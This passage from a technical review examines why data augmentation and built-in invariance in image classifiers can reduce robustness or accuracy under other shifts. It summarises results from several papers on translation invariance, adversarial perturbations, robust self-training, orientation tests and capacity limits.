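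Shifman and Weiss summarise the first column as about 40% for the leading models of the time and 11% for AFC. This test is strict, because two almost equally similar images can swap places after a tiny change. Labels were much more stable. Still, AFC's failures show that exact invariance to cyclic shifts does not fully carry over to realistic ones. OpenCLIP also failed, so training on billions of images did not teach it invariance either.

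Vision transformers can also be made exactly invariant to cyclic translations. Shifman and Weiss list two such transformers from 2023, with consistency of 99.98% and 100%, but those figures do not cover realistic translations.

Their own remedy, the last row of the table, changes the input instead of the network:

1. Give every smaller crop of the image a score that depends only on the pixels inside it.
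2. Choose the crop with the highest score, excluding crops at the edge.
3. Classify only that crop.

After a small move, the same crop is usually available and still has the highest score, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. The score doesn't need to locate the object, so even a fixed random filter can compute it.

The method fails only if the winning crop is close enough to the edge for a move to remove it, or if a better one enters. For an image $n$ pixels wide, crops $k$ pixels wide and moves of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the chance that every move leaves the choice unchanged is at least

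$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

if the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere. With $n=224$ and $k=140$, this is 91% for one pixel but only 42% for nine. Smaller crops improve the guarantee but show the network less of the image.

Crop selection needs no retraining, but it lowers accuracy. DINOv2 dropped from 84.1% to 82.4%, and a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, dropped more, from 78.3% to 72.9%.

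### The cost in adversarial robustness

Building invariance into a network can also make it less robust to something else. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two grey images of $d$ pixels, one with a white dot and one with a black dot. If grey is 0 and the dots are +1 and −1, the images are a distance of 2 apart. An unrestricted linear classifier can put its boundary halfway between them, so an attacker has to change an image by a distance of 1 to fool it.

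A linear classifier that must also recognise the dots after any cyclic translation cannot use their position. Its best option is to give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the average brightness. An attacker can then fool it by changing every pixel slightly, for a total distance of $1/\sqrt d$ in an image with $d$ pixels. For an image 28 pixels square, that is 1/28, or about 0.036, instead of 1.

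Singla and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide two-layer networks on this task. They also trained networks on MNIST that differed only in how far the convolution wrapped around the image. More wrapping raised consistency under translation from 18% to 98% and made the networks less robust to adversarial perturbations. This is good evidence that the invariance itself reduced robustness, at least in small networks.

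The evidence from large networks is weaker. AlexNet, an early convolutional network with dense layers, was less consistent under translation than newer convolutional networks but more robust to attack. Vision transformers were likewise less consistent and more robust than ResNets. However, these architectures differ in many other ways, any of which could affect robustness.

The harm also depends on the data. In one artificial task whose classes were waves of different frequencies, the invariant network was two to three times as hard to fool as a fully connected one. Translating a wave produces only combinations of the same two basic waves, so the classifier loses little by being invariant.

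Singla and colleagues liken building in an invariance to training a fully connected network on every translated copy of its images. If that comparison holds, the dot example is another case of negative transfer, because the classifier becomes tolerant of translation only by no longer using a cue that protected it from small perturbations.

### Symmetries that nobody can specify

Discarding information about position can also lower ordinary accuracy. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* notes that sofas tend to be near the bottom of photographs and sky near the top. Azulay and Weiss warn that strict invariance might hurt performance on datasets where photographers usually place objects in similar positions.

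Architecture can guarantee only invariances that a designer can specify exactly. Translation is easy to specify because a simple rule describes every move, and the opposite move undoes it if nothing has left the frame. Fog is harder because it hides detail that no later step can recover, and its effect depends on the distance to each object. A new camera may change colour, sharpness and compression in ways its makers never published. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained networks lost accuracy on fog, and exact translation invariance would not have prevented this because nothing in the images had moved.

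## Whether the harm comes from the data or from the way networks learn

Augmentation against one shift may lower accuracy on another because the task allows no classifier that is accurate under both, or because such a classifier exists but training does not find it. Better data or a different training method could remove the harm in the second case, but in the first the only option is to decide which shift matters more.

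### Perturbations that exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a task in which no classifier can resist two kinds of perturbation at once. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ most of the time. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1. Since $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ is small ($\alpha$ is a constant), a single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting $y$, but the sum of a few hundred usually has the same sign as $y$.

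An attacker who is allowed to change every feature by up to $2\eta$ can move the mean of every weak feature from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, but cannot flip the strong feature. If the attacker is instead allowed to change only one feature, by 2, they can flip the strong feature but hardly affect the sum of the weak ones.

| True label | Attack | Strong feature suggests | Weak features suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
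| +1 | small change to every weak feature | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | large change to the strong feature | +1 | −1 |

The two attacked images look alike but have opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the signs reversed. A classifier's accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, so their average is 50%, no better than guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh call two sets of perturbations, $S_1$ and $S_2$, mutually exclusive if every classifier $f$ satisfies

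$$\tfrac12\big[R(f;S_1)+R(f;S_2)\big]\geq\frac{1}{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes and $R(f;S)$ is the error rate when an attacker picks the worst perturbation in $S$ for each image. With two classes, the bound is 1/2.

They also prove that robustness to small pixel noise and robustness to small rotations or translations are nearly mutually exclusive. In this version the features form a grid, and the strong feature varies around the label $y$ instead of being exactly +1 or −1. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them doesn't help an attacker, who has to move the strong feature instead. A small rotation or translation can swap it with the feature at any of $N$ nearby positions.

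Among $N$ noisy values, a few are likely to resemble the strong feature of the opposite class. The attacker moves one of these into the strong feature's place, which hides the real one among the weak features. The result is almost indistinguishable from an image with a flipped strong feature, so the argument from the table applies again. The average error against both attacks is at least

$$\tfrac12-O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

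where the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of positions grows. Translations of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N=49$. With $\alpha=2$ and at least 200 weak features, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against pixel noise, and a different one can do so against translations. Any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

### Training one network against two attacks

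The conflict is much milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on two kinds of perturbation at once, using for each image whichever one fooled the network more. In the last column of the table, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both perturbations.

| Images | Attacks | Separate networks, each against its own attack | One network against both |
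|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixel noise; rotation and translation | 91.4%; 94.6% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixel noise; large changes to a few pixels | 71.0%; 66.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixel noise; rotation and translation | 71.0%; about 83% | 65.7% |

A single network could at best match the lower of the two separate figures, so training for both lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points here. Tramèr and Boneh put the usual drop at 5 to 10 points.

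They also caution that their artificial task is much simpler than real data, and some of the lost accuracy on real images seems to come from training. The CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they could fit both perturbations and failed only on new images.

A simple combination of two networks would also have done better on average, with about 77% accuracy compared with 73.0% for the best single network. In these tests, a rotated or translated CIFAR-10 image has black pixels where the picture has moved away from the edge. A program could send images with such pixels to the network trained on rotations and translations, and all others to the network trained on noise. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the failure to learn such a rule may reflect a limitation of adversarial training.

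Their worst result, on MNIST with three kinds of pixel noise, was also partly a failure of training. Networks trained on one kind of noise withstood it on 72% to 91% of images, but the best network trained on all three withstood them all on only 52.4%. That network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which left the attack used in training with no gradient to follow. It therefore appeared robust during training, but other attacks could still fool it.

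In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial pixel noise and random rotations of up to 180 degrees. They improved its robustness to both kinds of perturbation by changing only the training schedule.

| Training | Worst-case pixel noise | Random rotations | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 34.0% | 92.9% |
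| Rotations only | 0.0% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Noise only | 44.9% | 33.1% | 80.1% |
| Noise first, then rotations | 0.0% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Both at full strength | 32.8% | 53.7% | 54.6% |
| Both, at gradually increasing strength | 36.0% | 61.4% | 65.0% |

Training on noise and then on rotations erased the robustness to noise. Gradually increasing the strength of both gave better results on all three measures than using full strength from the start. Both approaches used the same network and images, so the full-strength network cannot have reached the best results the task allows. The gradually trained network still did much worse than the specialised networks, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that gap is unavoidable.

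Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for a task similar to Tramèr and Boneh's, in which the strong feature matches the label with probability $p$. If accuracy under pixel noise is at least $1-e$, then accuracy on randomly rotated inputs is at most $ep/(1-p)$. However, rotation leaves the strong feature in place, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right with probability $p$ under both pixel noise and rotation. With $p=0.9$, it scores 90% on both, which is the theorem's limit, so the trade-off applies only to accuracy above that level.

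### Worst-case and average accuracy

The theorem about noise and translation assumes an attacker who knows the label and picks the worst perturbation for each image, but Zhang and colleagues moved digits without regard to their labels and measured average accuracy.

The difference is large even in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task. With 200 weak features and $\alpha=2$, a small translation cannot affect 152 of the weak features. A classifier that adds up those 152 is right about 96% of the time, whether or not the image has moved. If an attacker changes each weak feature by $2\eta$ against the label, accuracy falls to 4%. If the changes have the same size but random directions, they mostly cancel and accuracy stays at about 95%. One classifier can therefore be robust to both translations and random noise, although robustness to translation and robustness to noise are nearly mutually exclusive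 in the worst case.

Average accuracy can still fall, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They tested MNIST networks, which were convolutional and ended in global pooling, on translations of up to 3 pixels in each direction.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Random translation | Worst translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 98.6% | 89.8% |
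| Adversarial pixel noise | 98.7% | 93.7% | 34.1% |
| Random rotations and translations | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.7% |

Training on adversarial noise lowered accuracy by 56 points under the worst translation but by only 5 points under a random one. The 5-point drop is still negative transfer. A general decline in accuracy explains little of it, because accuracy on unaltered digits fell by only 0.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training lowered accuracy by 10 points on random translations and 12 on unaltered images, so there is no sign of harm specific to translation.

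### Correct data that makes a fit worse

Correctly labelled extra data can increase a model's error even when a perfect solution exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a linear model with more weights than the data can determine. The model uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the training data.

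Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training point is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The weights that fit this point with the smallest sum of squares are (0, 0, 1). Now add the point (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1. The first two weights must now sum to 1, and the sum of squares is smallest when they are equal, so the new fit is (0.5, 0.5, 1).

The squared error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.25, while the squared error in the second rises from 0 to 0.25. How much each one matters depends on the test data. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the average squares of the first two inputs, and assume that the inputs are uncorrelated. The expected squared error on test data changes as follows:

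$$\lambda_1\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{4}$$

The error rises if $\lambda_2>3\lambda_1$, meaning the second input varies more than three times as much as the first. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=5$, it rises from 1 to 1.5.

Raghunathan and colleagues study error on ordinary test data, but the same arithmetic applies to an unseen shift. If both inputs have an average square of 1 on ordinary data, the added point lowers the error there from 1 to 0.5. Under a shift that raises $\lambda_2$ to 5, the added point increases the error.

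The added point is correct, since the first two true weights sum to 1. The harm comes from the preference for small weights, which splits that sum equally between the two weights even though their true values are 1 and 0. Raghunathan and colleagues show that extra data cannot raise the error if the inputs are uncorrelated and all vary equally, or if the data determine every weight.

They also give an example of fitting a curve to a staircase function. The smoothest curve through a few training points is a straight line that stays fairly close to the staircase. Augmentation with small sideways moves forces the curve to be flat near each training point, and the smoothest curve that does this is far from the staircase in regions with little data.

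For real images, they argue that a robust and accurate classifier must exist whenever people cannot notice the perturbations, because human vision is such a classifier. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images, but the drop shrank as the labelled training set grew. One would expect this if a good solution existed but the network had too little data to find it.

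### Unlabelled images as a remedy

Raghunathan and colleagues recommend robust self-training, an existing method that uses extra images without labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use this network to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with the perturbations included.

In the linear example, unlabelled data provide the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The method still requires the first two weights to sum to 1, but otherwise keeps predictions on typical inputs as close as possible to those of the original fit, which means minimising $\lambda_1w_1^2+\lambda_2w_2^2$. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=5$, the fitted weights are (5/6, 1/6, 1) and the error is 1/6, compared with 1 for the original fit and 1.5 after ordinary augmentation. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in this linear setting, with unlimited unlabelled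 data, the method never does worse than the original fit on ordinary test data.

They then tested self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. Adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5% and accuracy on unaltered images from 87.3% to 91.8%, still below the 95.2% from ordinary training. Training with random rotations and translations had not lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Adding self-training raised that accuracy from 95.1% to 95.8% and accuracy under the worst rotation and translation from 67.7% to 70.9%.

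These gains are on unaltered images and shifts seen in training. The method protects accuracy on images like those in the unlabelled set, so protecting accuracy on fog would presumably require unlabelled photographs of fog. Such photographs are easier to collect than labelled ones, but any wrong labels the first network gave them would be used in training.

### Moved digits

A classifier can be accurate on both vertical and horizontal translations. People recognise a digit wherever it is, and a convolutional network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on translations in both directions was 99.5% accurate on random ones. Translations that push the digit out of the frame limit accuracy in each direction, but they do not mean that greater accuracy in one direction requires less in the other.

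The harm therefore seems to come from the way the networks learn, but the training data still matter. Vertically moved digits don't determine how a network should treat horizontally moved ones, just as the added point in the linear example didn't determine how to divide the sum. That treatment depends on the learning method unless the training data also include horizontally moved digits.

The source of the harm also depends on which cues are available. In the earlier toy example, the harm came from the task when there were only two cues, and from the preference for small weights when there were three.

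The choice of training examples can make a large difference even on shifts included in training. When Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on random rotations and translations, its accuracy under the worst translation fell from 60.4% to 45.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 76.0% to 66.0%. When they kept the same range of rotations and translations but drew ten random versions of each photograph and trained on the one with the highest loss, the two accuracies were 61.2% and 76.1%.

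### When orientation predicts the label

Rotation can create a conflict that no training method could remove. An upside-down 9 may look just like an upright 6, and a classifier that labels one correctly must then get the other wrong, as in Tramèr and Boneh's table.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests to run on a dataset before augmenting it. The first checks whether the dataset has a preferred orientation by training a small network to distinguish the original images from randomly rotated copies. If every orientation is equally common, the network cannot exceed 50% accuracy. If the dataset uses only one of $r$ possible orientations, the best possible accuracy is $1-1/(2r)$, or 87.5% for quarter turns, because one random copy in four stays upright and is indistinguishable from an original.

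The other test measures whether orientation predicts the label. An untrained network assigns an orientation to each image, and a second model predicts the label from that orientation alone. Lawrence and colleagues then divide the second model's loss on randomly rotated images by its loss on the originals. A ratio well above 1 means augmentation would destroy useful information.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* found strongly preferred orientations in every dataset it tested, but the effects of augmentation and built-in symmetry varied, according to Hofgard's summary of the paper. Both methods had little benefit and did slight harm on MNIST, and they lowered performance on ModelNet40, a set of 3D object models. On QM9, a set of molecules, they improved predictions of nearly every property. The ratio was high where the methods did harm and low where they helped, so a preferred orientation is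 a problem mainly when it predicts the label.

MNIST digits all lie near the middle of the image, so a digit's position should reveal very little about which digit it is. Moving the digits should therefore destroy almost no useful information, which is another reason to doubt that the task itself causes the harm.

Augmentation can also discard useful information when the true label does not depend on orientation. Lawrence and colleagues analyse a linear model in which only invariant features determine the label, but other features correlate strongly with them. Without augmentation, the model can use these other features in place of the invariant ones, but augmentation makes them useless. Losing them can raise the error when the model has more weights than training examples. When the model has clearly fewer weights than examples, augmentation always helps in their analysis, even if the data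 have a preferred orientation.

### When augmentation gives exact invariance

Augmentation usually makes a network only approximately invariant, but *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) identifies conditions under which the best solution for a linear network is exactly invariant. A linear network has no activation functions between its layers, so it is equivalent to a single matrix $W$. The loss must be squared error, and the augmentation must apply every transformation in a finite group $G$, such as the four quarter turns, to every image.

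The reason is visible in the loss for a single image $x$. If $\bar x$ is the average of all its transformed copies, then

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\|Wgx-y\|^2=\|W\bar x-y\|^2+\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\|W(gx-\bar x)\|^2$$

The last term is zero only if the output is the same for every copy. Otherwise, averaging the copies before applying $W$ removes that term and leaves the other unchanged, without requiring a wider network. So the best $W$ is invariant, provided the training images are varied enough to determine it. Duan and Montúfar prove that a network with the invariance built in has the same solution.

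They checked this on 1,000 MNIST digits, each in all four orientations, leaving out the 9s because they resemble rotated 6s. Pixels that a quarter turn maps onto each other ended up with nearly equal weights. The non-invariant part of $W$ grew early in training before shrinking towards zero, so stopping too soon would have left the network sensitive to rotation.

The result guarantees invariance only to the transformations in the group. For example, a linear classifier trained on vertical translations learns to use column sums, which still change when the image moves sideways. If images wrap around at the edges, adding all horizontal translations to the training leaves the classifier only the total brightness to use, which is a poor guide to which digit the image shows. Linear classifiers therefore cannot be both invariant to all translations and accurate on digits, while networks with activation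 functions can come close to being both. Whether robustness to two shifts is possible on a task depends on the kind of classifier.

Duan and Montúfar note that their equivalence generally fails for more complicated networks or other losses. In their experiments with activation functions, augmented networks reached a loss similar to that of networks with built-in invariance, but more expressive models had more trouble learning invariance from data.

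### Limited capacity

Even unlimited data and perfect training may not produce an invariant model if the model is too small. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, illustrate this with the similarity between two directions in space:

$$x\cdot y=x_1y_1+x_2y_2+x_3y_3$$

This value stays the same when both directions rotate together. A model that can compute only two products has to leave out one axis, so its output changes under rotation. The only rotation-invariant model with two products outputs a constant, which is less accurate. The most accurate two-product model is therefore not rotation-invariant, even though the task is.

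For a model with $k$ such products and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Chlon and Chlon prove that insisting on symmetry raises the loss by exactly

$$\frac{U_k-I_k}{2\sigma^2}$$

$U_k$ is the signal in the $k$ strongest directions. $I_k$ is the most signal the model can capture if it must use all or none of each group of equivalent directions. With three equivalent directions of strength 1 and two products, $U_2=2$ and $I_2=0$, so the penalty for symmetry is $1/\sigma^2$.

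The same limit applies to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare pieces of the input, because each comparison uses a fixed number of products. When Chlon and Chlon trained heads with squared error on three-dimensional directions, the heads broke rotation symmetry at exactly the predicted sizes.

Duan and Montúfar's narrow networks can remain invariant because they process one input at a time instead of comparing two. The digit networks also process one image at a time, so this result doesn't explain their loss of accuracy. But a vision transformer compares patches of an image, so its heads could face this limit. Chlon and Chlon suggest varying the head size to check for it, since the asymmetry should drop sharply at sizes that fit whole groups of directions.
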